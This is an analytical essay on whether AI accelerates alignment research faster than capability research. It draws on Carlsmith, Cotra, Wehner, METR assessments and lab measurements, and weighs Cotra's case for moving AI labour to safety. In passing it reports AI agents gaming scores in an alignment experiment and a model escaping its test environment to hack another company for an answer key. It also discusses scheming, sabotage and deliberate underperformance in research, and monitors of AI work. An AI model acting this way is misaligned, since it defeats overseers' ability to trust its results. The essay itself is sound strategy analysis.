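In what Carlsmith calls normal science, no single score measures progress, but researchers can still test their ideas. They ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what their explanation predicts for the next experiment. Biology and physics work this way, and mathematics also counts because people are good at checking proofs. Carlsmith also includes a lot of alignment research, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer, then altering its internal workings to see whether the answer changes as predicted. Compared with biologists, alignment researchers have excellent access to what they study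 and can run experiments at computer speed.

Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal proof can settle in time, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future. In alignment, it includes working out which dangers to expect from models that do not exist yet, clarifying what it means for a system to be an agent, and judging an overall strategy. Research belongs in this category because of how people check it, not how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it would not count because physicists could test its predictions.

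AI may speed up conceptual alignment work least, because developers need to recognise good research to train an AI to produce it, or to get it from an AI that already can. They can evaluate number-go-up research with automatic scores and normal science largely with experiments. For conceptual research they have to rely on human judgement, and philosophers still disagree about questions they have argued over for centuries. An AI might learn to write what its judges find persuasive, even if it is wrong. A developer could have thousands of copies writing arguments and still not know which arguments to act on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

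Carlsmith isn't sure that conceptual work will be harder to automate. AI models already seem decent at philosophy, and arguments don't have to wait for experiments. Capability researchers also face some of the same problems, since a model that cheats on its tests or flatters the person asking can spoil their work too. They have strong commercial reasons to fix this, and alignment could benefit. But a bad training run usually wastes time and money, while developers who rely on a flawed argument that a powerful model is safe may not get a second chance. In a reply to a reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls it "very possible" that capability research is inherently easier to automate.

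Carlsmith more hopefully suggests automating the testable part of alignment research first and using it to improve the rest. Automated researchers could run many experiments on ways of judging research, using questions whose answers humans already know, and then apply the best methods to conceptual work. This seems the most promising way to keep conceptual work from delaying everything else, though it takes calendar time, which would be scarce in a fast takeoff.

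Theoretical work needs the least compute of any safety research, so by the labour argument it should gain the most from AI, but it is also the hardest to check.

### Which field speeds up first

Wehner imagines two worlds to show how much it matters whether AI speeds up safety or capability research first. In World 1, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research gets no large speedup until 2032 because it needs new insights and clearer feedback. In World 2, AI greatly speeds up safety research in 2030, but capability research gets no similar speedup until 2032 because it still depends mainly on more compute.

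Suppose for simplicity that the field that goes second has a speedup of 1 until 2032. In World 1 the speedup ratio is then 0.1, and over two years capability research makes 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace while safety research makes two. In World 2 the ratio is 10 and the figures are reversed. Even if both fields have a speedup of 10 from 2032 onwards, so that the ratio is 1, safety research in World 1 starts that period 18 years' worth of progress behind.

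To guess which world is more likely, Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, averaging personal judgements with those of three AI models. Higher scores mean AI should speed up an area more easily. Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, because safety research scores higher on being limited by labour rather than compute (8.1 against 4.5) but lower on the quality of feedback (3.4 against 7.5). Capability research leads overall because it also relies less on new insights, has more commercial value to companies and gives a scheming AI less reason to sabotage it.

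Wehner spent about a week on this and says the result is sensitive to the weights. Recalculating the averages shows that the weight on labour versus compute would have to more than double, from 2.5 to about 5.4, for safety to average higher than capabilities. So someone who thinks compute is by far the main bottleneck could reasonably expect World 2.

The averages also hide large differences between research areas. Testing for dangerous capabilities scores 5.93, and AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, scores 5.78. Both score higher than improvements to pre-training algorithms, at 5.37. Alignment theory has the maximum score for being short of labour, but it comes last overall with 4.04 because progress is hard to verify. AI could therefore greatly speed up a developer's safety testing while barely speeding up its work on alignment theory.

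The gap in feedback speed may narrow as models improve. One commenter argued that once an AI can handle most week-long tasks, the obvious way to test whether a change has improved it is to give it harder tasks, which take even longer. Capability researchers would then need quicker substitutes. They already have a good one for pre-training, and efficiency work mostly avoids the problem because it holds the model's abilities constant. Many safety experiments could still take minutes or hours. If this is right, the speedup ratio could rise during takeoff, though a developer in World 1 would already have lost time.

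### Equal labour, unequal progress

Suppose a developer gives safety and capability research equal amounts of AI labour, enough to make the researchers in each field ten times as fast, and leaves compute for experiments unchanged. Under Redwood Research's formula, capability research becomes 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. A third of capability progress comes from larger training runs, which the added labour does not speed up, so the overall capability speedup is 2.7.

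Safety research depends more on labour than capability research does, so we give it an exponent of 0.8, though this value is only an assumption. Ten times as much labour would then make safety research 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast, except for any conceptual work that AI cannot speed up at all. Amdahl's formula accounts for that work and gives the speedup for the whole field.

| Share of safety work that AI cannot speed up | Safety speedup | Capability speedup | Speedup ratio |
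|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.75 |

Labour is the same in every row, but safety research advances more than twice as much as capability research in the first row and less than capability research in the last. The two speedups are equal when AI cannot help with about a quarter of safety work. Safety research would advance more in the last row if researchers could partly replace the conceptual work with extra experiments, as in Kwa's more general formula.

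If they cannot, giving safety more labour speeds up safety research only slightly. In the last row, the developer would have to give safety 70 percent of the AI labour, instead of half, to make the two speedups equal. Safety's speedup would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1, while capability's would fall from 2.7 to 2.1.

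## What has been measured about AI's speedup of each kind of research

No published study has estimated the speedup ratio. The measurements of capability research come from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and show how fast models are improving or how much of the research AI does. The measurements of safety research are mostly experiments in which AI agents work on small problems with clear scores. Together, these measurements give a rough lower limit on the ratio in late 2026, but they cannot show whether it was above or below 1.

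### Capability progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the speedup of capability research. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

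The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure could range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

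Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise improved at the old rate. The public models alone could support that explanation, which would be less worrying because a jump might not be repeated. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers catch up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the conclusion.

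METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, progress would be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI's speedup is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates.

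| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | Pace without AI's 80 percent | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.1 |

AI already helped somewhat during the earlier period, so the speedup compared with having no AI is probably a little higher. The main estimate is close to the 1.5 calculated from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. This is somewhat reassuring because the two calculations use different data.

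Estimating how much faster individual researchers have become is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling of overall progress. Since part of that progress comes from larger training runs, better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers who have been progressing faster for months have already used up more of the easy ideas.

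Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12, which seems to confirm this, but such reports are weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. In a METR experiment that Kwa describes, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. The experiment used AI from early 2025, but it shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. Kwa's central estimate, based only on code output, is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as fast by the second quarter of 2026. Better models and help with tasks other than coding could explain some of the gap between 2.5 and 10, but the rest suggests that at least one of the two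 estimates is far off.

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its internal ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private one it called an overall speedup of more than 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models rather than on observations of current ones.

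### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that its model, Claude, leads. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, a figure reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude did the rating itself. If it consistently overrates its contribution, both figures are too high, but that alone could hardly produce such a large rise. A change in how Claude rates its work over those months would be a more serious problem.

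If the 26 percent now takes no human time and everything else takes as long as before, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The real speedup could be smaller, because people have to check Claude's work, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that humans lead.

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, groups tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

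| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

These are estimates of how many tasks the agents finished without human intervention. The success rate also depends heavily on the type of task. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. Under the same assumptions as for Claude's 26 percent, a team that only monitored training runs would work almost five times as fast, and one that only wrote this code 1.3 times as fast. A field's speedup therefore depends a lot on its mix of tasks, and safety and capability research may have quite different mixes.

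OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes some limits of this kind of data. An AI classifier decides whether a task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate does not apply to all their work. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the report needed at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes misses a lot of useful help.

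By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and this daily use had risen to $2,400 by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had far more compute by then.

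Agents still do little of the high-level planning at OpenAI. The company considers its systems "research interns" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to METR, AI at Anthropic could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. So in late 2026, both companies had AI that did a large amount of research work, but neither had an Automated Coder.

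### Alignment research with a clear score

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Researchers, most of them connected to Anthropic, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions in a document. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model.

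The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score. They shared their results, so each could build on the others' findings. The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour across several benchmarks. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities failed. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden to check that the improvement was real. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

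For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and revise their methods, whereas the people had to submit ideas untested. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

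The difference in cost is clearer than the difference in speed. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the initial survey or the chips that trained the models. A researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. Both took roughly a working day, although the human researchers' ideas still had to go through training afterwards.

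The agents also performed similarly in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. For this kind of problem, human guidance seems to add little once people have chosen the benchmarks, which fits the additive model of research better than the multiplicative one. The result is weaker evidence about problems where nobody knows what to measure.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the model's score on an automated behaviour test to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to what a developer would want in crunch time, when existing models would have to align their successors. But Sonnet was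 optimising for the same test that produced the final score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

Fast tests made these results possible. Five agents can test 150 methods in 15 hours if each test takes half an hour. But if a failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for three days, testing 150 methods takes them 90 days. The researchers worry that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

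The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

### Choosing what to work on

When there is no score to improve, AI has to judge which research is promising, and it seems to be much worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. With only 92 pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so the model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test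 on three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The test is too small to rank the models, but it gives no sign that their judgement is improving along with their other abilities.

This would lower the speedup ratio only if AI were worse at judging safety research than capability research, and other tests suggest that poor judgement is a more general problem. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests models on machine-learning proposals that experts have also judged. With an ordinary prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B recognised all the sound proposals but only 5 percent of the unsound ones, because it approved almost everything. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 56 percent of the unsound proposals but only 74 percent of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

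*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models could produce good research ideas. It had six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and write more than 90,000 proposals, which it compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models often chose problems and methods similar to the researchers' but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled, which suggests that these were not simply good ideas that researchers hadn't published.

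Bad judgement may still cost safety research more, since it more often lacks a benchmark that would expose a poor idea.

### What the ratio could be

Suppose AI makes capability research at Anthropic 1.6 times as fast, as in METR's main estimate. Unless AI slows safety research down, the safety speedup is at least 1, so the speedup ratio is at least 1/1.6, or about 0.6. With the highest estimate in the first table, the minimum is just under 0.5. Wehner's World 1, where the ratio is 0.1, therefore does not describe Anthropic in late 2026. It could still describe crunch time, because the minimum falls as the capability speedup rises.

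There is no similar upper limit, because nobody has measured the speedup of safety research as a whole. The experiment on ten alignment failures covers only one part of it. If AI could do that part instantly but helped with nothing else, that part would have to make up 38 percent of all safety research for the safety speedup to reach 1.6 and the ratio to reach 1.

AI also writes code for safety researchers. Suppose they too work 2.5 times as fast, as in Kwa's estimate. With the labour exponents from the previous section, including the assumed 0.8 for safety, safety research would then be about 2.1 times as fast and capability research 1.4 times, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio falls to about 1 if AI cannot help with 40 percent of safety work, and to about 0.9 if it cannot help with 60 percent. All three cases seem possible, so the evidence does not show which field AI was speeding up more.

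### How to measure it directly

The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. A developer could take a random sample of its safety and capability projects, let only some of the teams use AI, and record how long each team takes to produce a result that independent experts accept. If AI cut the average safety project from 20 days to 10 and the average capability project from 20 days to 8, the speedups would be 2 for safety and 2.5 for capabilities, a ratio of 0.8. The sample would have to include conceptual projects, because AI may help with those least.

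It may be too late to run that version. Kwa reports that METR could not run a new trial in which some software developers had to work without AI, because developers are now too attached to it. An AI developer could instead give some teams ten times as much AI labour as others, or restrict some to last year's models. This would show how much each field gains from additional AI labour, which the developer needs to know to divide up its compute, though it would not show the full speedup.

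Expert approval is also an imperfect measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. A trial that counted such work as finished would overstate the safety speedup. Reviewers could recheck the results after six months, and the organisers could add some deliberately flawed results to measure how many the reviewers miss.

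An easier first step would be for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish separate figures for their safety and capability teams. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into categories such as designing experiments, writing code and analysing results, so it could compare success rates between the two fields within each category. This would show whether AI completes a smaller share of the safety work, though it would not produce a speedup ratio. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like its automation index, and they could ask for the same breakdown. They may not get it, since Anthropic dropped, midway through METR's assessment, a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety.

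## The case for moving most AI labour to safety

Ajeya Cotra proposes moving as much AI labour as possible out of capability research during crunch time and using it to protect people from the next, stronger models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra describes how each generation of AIs, starting with the first that can automate research, would work on controlling and aligning the next.

If AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety research is left to humans, who are few and slow by comparison, the humans will probably run out of time. Carlsmith calls this "a recipe for disaster" unless safety turns out to need very little work. But an AI workforce that can fit ten years of capability progress into one might do the same for much of safety research, if the developer gives it that work.

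People have used a technology to counter problems it created before. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. Cotra grants that many people who worry about AI find the plan to use AI for safety work crazy, because it relies on the source of the problem to fix it. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of it in their stated safety plans.

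The proposal rests on five premises:

1. There is a period when AI is very useful but still controllable, and people can recognise it when it comes.
2. AI labour in that period is good enough at safety work to make a real difference.
3. People can trust the results.
4. Developers actually move the labour to safety.
5. The results arrive before much stronger systems do.

### What counts as safety labour

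Cotra's list starts with alignment but includes many other kinds of work. AIs that are good at finding security flaws could fix those in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them. AI could also help detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment to defend against biological misuse. Cotra also includes help with collective decisions, such as finding policies that most people can accept, or terms on which the United States and China might agree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds work on institutions, such as preparing laws on property in space and removing bureaucracy that keeps governments from using advanced AI.

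A definition this broad makes the safety share easy to inflate. A developer that sells security audits could report a large share while doing hardly any alignment work. The other kinds of safety work also depend on alignment. Cotra points out that an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have as much reason to do bad biodefence research as bad alignment research.

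### Recognising the window

The period of manageable AI may be too short for Cotra's plan, which needs it to last at least six months to a year. Lifland forecasts a 30 percent chance that AI will go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year.

People outside the companies could also miss it. Cotra doubts that benchmark scores alone will alarm anyone, because models soon reach the top of each benchmark and researchers then write a harder one. A clear rise in a company's own research productivity would be much more convincing, but it comes late. The company also may not want to publish its productivity figures, because fast progress encourages competitors to copy its methods and slow progress worries investors.

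Cotra proposes that companies publish their best internal benchmark scores about every three months, whether or not they have released a model. They would also report the fraction of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, which shows how much authority people have handed over. Cotra wants these figures to be public because a small government office could not interpret them fast enough. Sounding the alarm would also take a broad public argument, and it would help a lot if a well-known sceptic changed sides.

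By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing some figures of this kind, though Anthropic kept much of the most informative evidence private. Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate how fast it is advancing. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that on 5 March Cotra published a post called "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", because predictions from January were already starting to come true. So people will probably recognise the window, but perhaps only after part of it has passed.

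### Is the labour good enough?

Developers work hardest on making models good at coding and AI research, where success is quick to check. AI helps Cotra with grant decisions and unusual questions much less than it helps Cotra's friends with machine learning research. An AI might write a convincing plan for making protective equipment but be unable to run the factory. A specialised AI could also become able to design pathogens before any AI understands medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures.

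But much of safety research is machine learning research, and the friends who get large speedups work on control and alignment. The measurements from 2026 are consistent with this. AI agents reduced well-understood alignment failures more than human ideas did, but the best model in *TASTE* may have done little better than guessing when it judged research proposals.

Carlsmith's target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This requires much less than superintelligence, and it cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which would itself qualify. So if humans could solve alignment alone, they could also solve it by building an alignment MVP, and probably faster. Carlsmith also expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of expert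 alignment research, so the ability should exist before control is lost, although getting the AI to use it honestly is a separate problem.

People can prepare for whatever AI will be worst at. Cotra's examples are stockpiling protective equipment, which takes years, and familiarising the public with the idea of a treaty to slow AI down, which may take just as long.

### Can people trust the work?

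Carlsmith describes several ways in which capable AI systems could fail to produce good research. They may be misaligned and sabotage it, or deliberately hold back effort. Even without a hostile aim, they may produce work that looks right but is wrong, because training rewarded them for satisfying their judges. And sometimes people cannot evaluate a result.

People usually judge research partly by the result and partly by where it came from. Someone who cannot follow string theory may still trust a textbook because of who wrote it. Researchers tend to have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work. They have much less such evidence about an AI, so they have to check its results more carefully.

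AI can help with the checking. A developer can break a large evaluation into smaller ones, have AIs argue opposite sides, or train AIs to imitate a slow and expensive check. It isn't clear how much these methods can help. As Carlsmith notes, a huge team of non-experts would struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, however well the task was divided. But the checks only have to work for research at the level of top human experts, which should be far easier than judging the work of a superintelligence. To predict how a model will behave where they can't check its answers, developers can also study how it behaves where they can, and examine its internal workings.

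The problem gets worse if an AI might be scheming, which means pursuing power while hiding its aims. Carlsmith suggests using AIs without long-term goals of their own where possible, and developing better ways to detect and prevent scheming. A developer could also use suspect AIs for research that it can check very thoroughly, but Carlsmith thinks this idea should scare people and that they should first look for a different plan. At best, it would be a temporary way to get the research needed to rule out scheming, and it would work better for experiments than for conceptual research, which is harder to check.

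Carlsmith, who gave a talk based on the essay in April 2025, thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and hoped that the first automated researchers would resemble them. Since then, an OpenAI model has broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Daniel Kokotajlo discusses the case in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The hack is a bad sign for automated research, where people need to know whether a good score reflects good work. But it is not good evidence of scheming, because the hack seems to have been aimed at a better score rather than power.

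### What unreliable work costs

Let s be the share of AI labour that goes to safety, and u the fraction of its work that is unreliable. Each hour of research needs c hours of checking, also by AI. If the checks catch every error and the developer discards the bad work, then

useful safety work = s × (1 − u) / (1 + c)

The table gives the result for a safety share of 60 percent of AI labour, in percent of all AI labour.

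| Unreliable work | Checking costs nothing | Half an hour per hour of research | One hour | Three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| 20% | 48 | 32 | 24 | 12 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 12 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

In the worst case, a developer that gives safety 60 percent of its AI labour gets 3 units of useful work, less than the 5 units a 5 percent share would provide if all the work were reliable and needed no checking. A 5 percent share would yield only 0.25 units under the same worst-case conditions. A developer that needs a fixed amount of sound safety research has to assign more labour if much of the work is bad, but the labour it moves from capabilities also produces less useful safety work. Raising the share from 5 to 60 percent adds 55 units in the best case and 2.75 in the worst.

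The case for a large share weakens much more if humans have to do the checking. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI researchers and 500 people who can each check the work of ten. Those people can keep up with 5,000 AI researchers, or 5 percent of the total, and any safety research beyond that would go unchecked. Most of the AI labour is therefore useful for safety only if AI also does most of the checking, and people would then have to trust the AI checkers.

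*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a similar limit. It summarises a rough draft of a plan for a responsible AI company that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. The plan assumes that, past a certain level of ability, smarter AIs would not produce more usable research, because the company would have to hold them back until people understood the results. Carlsmith suggests that people could instead review the research as it comes out and intervene only when they find a problem. This avoids the delay, but later work may depend on a mistake by the time someone notices it.

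Real checks also miss some errors. If half the work is unreliable and the checks miss one error in ten, about 9 percent of the accepted results are wrong. Suppose the argument that a new model is safe relies on ten such results, and that errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is then 39 percent, compared with 78 percent if a fifth of the work is unreliable. For an argument like this, more reliable researchers may help more than extra ones.

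### Will developers move the labour?

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't redirect much labour to safety. Alignment might also turn out to be extremely hard, but Cotra considers that less likely. When Cotra gave the interview, companies' safety plans made no quantitative claims about how much AI or human labour would go to safety in the last stage before highly capable AI. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart people might have only 100 of them, or 0.1 percent, working on safety.

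Pressure from competitors is the main reason a company might not move most of its AI labour to safety, but there are others. Customers pay for ordinary products far more readily than for biodefence or moral philosophy, and some company leaders might prefer to use the labour to gain power for themselves. Even a willing company could spend half of the short time available debating what to do.

Large companies are bad at sudden changes, so Cotra wants the safety share of internal AI use to rise steadily as models improve. They would need to start early, because a share that began at 0.1 percent and doubled every three months would take more than two years to reach 60 percent. At the same rate, a share that began at 5 percent would take about 11 months.

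The *Distillation* bases its draft plan on a company willing to make large sacrifices for safety, but expects something "much less reasonable" to happen in practice. Some employees seem to want outside help. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan to slow AI down.

### Buying AI labour from outside

If developers won't redirect AI labour to safety, philanthropies could try to buy it. Cotra considered this for Open Philanthropy, where more than 80 percent of grant money went to salaries. Once AI does better work than most of the people a foundation like this funds, the foundation might spend most of its money on AI labour, possibly billions of dollars during crunch time.

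The agents in the experiment on ten alignment failures cost about $4 an hour each at 2026 prices, so $1 billion would keep about 28,500 of them working continuously for a year, not counting chips for their experiments. By comparison, in the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 AI researchers, a 5 percent safety share starts with only 5,000 copies.

A foundation might not spend the money in time. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee typically proposed a grant, which then went through two to four layers of managers. That process is poorly suited to deciding on a billion dollars in a few weeks. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, admitted that he would hesitate for fear of wasting $10 billion on a false alarm. AI may also be excellent at technical safety research but still bad at choosing grants, leaving a few dozen people to direct an enormous AI workforce. Cotra suggests that foundations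 keep testing whether AI can do their grantees' work, and track how much they spend on it, so that a large purchase would not be a sudden change.

The best models also have to be for sale. Cotra expects them to be for sale at the start of crunch time, because the leading companies will probably be within about a month of each other and will need the revenue. This could change later if research speeds up. If a company's research output doubles every six months, a one-month lead puts it 12 percent ahead of its nearest rival, but if output doubles every month, the same lead puts it 100 percent ahead. A company that far ahead could sell a weaker model and keep the best one for itself.

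Even if developers sell access to their best models, it may be too expensive, because they could use the same chips to train stronger models. If the price rose tenfold, $1 billion would pay for only 2,850 agents. Foundations can partly protect themselves by owning shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia, which should rise with the price of compute. They could also buy chips and rent them out until the last stage before highly capable AI, then take them back for their own use. But they would still need a developer's permission to run its latest model on those chips, and they should negotiate this before the model becomes too valuable to share.

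### Labour in place of time

Even perfectly trustworthy AIs could finish safety research too late, because some research consists of steps that running more copies of an AI cannot shorten. Several people therefore think that no feasible amount of AI labour can replace years of slowdown.

Kokotajlo holds a qualified version of this view. He thinks vast numbers of aligned AIs would probably need years rather than months, and he doesn't expect the world to allow enough time. He compares the extra resources needed to align AI to those needed to put seat belts and airbags in a car, and thinks developers going at maximum speed cannot spare them. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. His colleague Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so,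 as opposed to just a single year".

The time available for safety work depends largely on politics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that strong international cooperation could provide ten years and the US government one to three. A leading company that used only its own lead would have two to nine months. The *Distillation* deals with roughly this last case, and the plan's originators say that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome". This is a serious problem for Cotra's proposal, because a single company with a short lead is the actor that could most easily adopt it.

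Others expect less from AI labour than Kokotajlo does. One commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that compute is "basically useless" for the theoretical alignment research they trust, and probably will be for a few more decades. On that view, 100,000 AI researchers would contribute nothing that matters. Another commenter says that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wants to use a long delay to make humans more intelligent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence until development can proceed safely, mainly because a loss of control could be irreversible.

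The claim that compute is useless seems too strong, because AI agents have already found better ways to reduce some alignment failures. The commenter could reply that these are the failures people already know how to measure, and that nobody has shown that AI can do the theoretical work. But a long slowdown is also hard to achieve. Semafor compares *AI 2040* to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. *AI 2040* itself gives something like its scenario a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Carlsmith wants automated alignment research partly because it matters most if developers can slow down only a little.

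Cotra also wants a slowdown, and thinks AI labour should go to safety work during it. Cotra would rather have AI progress continue slowly than stop for ten years and then jump. AI labour could also help make a slowdown possible, for instance by designing ways for countries to verify that others are keeping to an agreement.

Moving labour to safety also slows capability research directly, but less than proportionally. Under Redwood Research's rough formula, progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55. If capability research lost 60 percent of its labour but kept all its compute for experiments, it would run at about 60 percent of its former pace, and 12 months of progress would take 20. Losing 90 percent of its labour would stretch the 12 months to about 43. To stretch them to ten years through labour cuts alone, a developer would have to leave capability research only about 1.5 percent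 of its labour. The formula may not hold for cuts this large, but it suggests that a delay of that length would also require restricting experiments and training runs.

Even someone who thinks AI labour is useless for alignment has some reason to support moving it to safety, because it would otherwise be used to make models more capable. They would presumably prefer to switch off the chips, though, since safety research can advance capabilities as a side effect.

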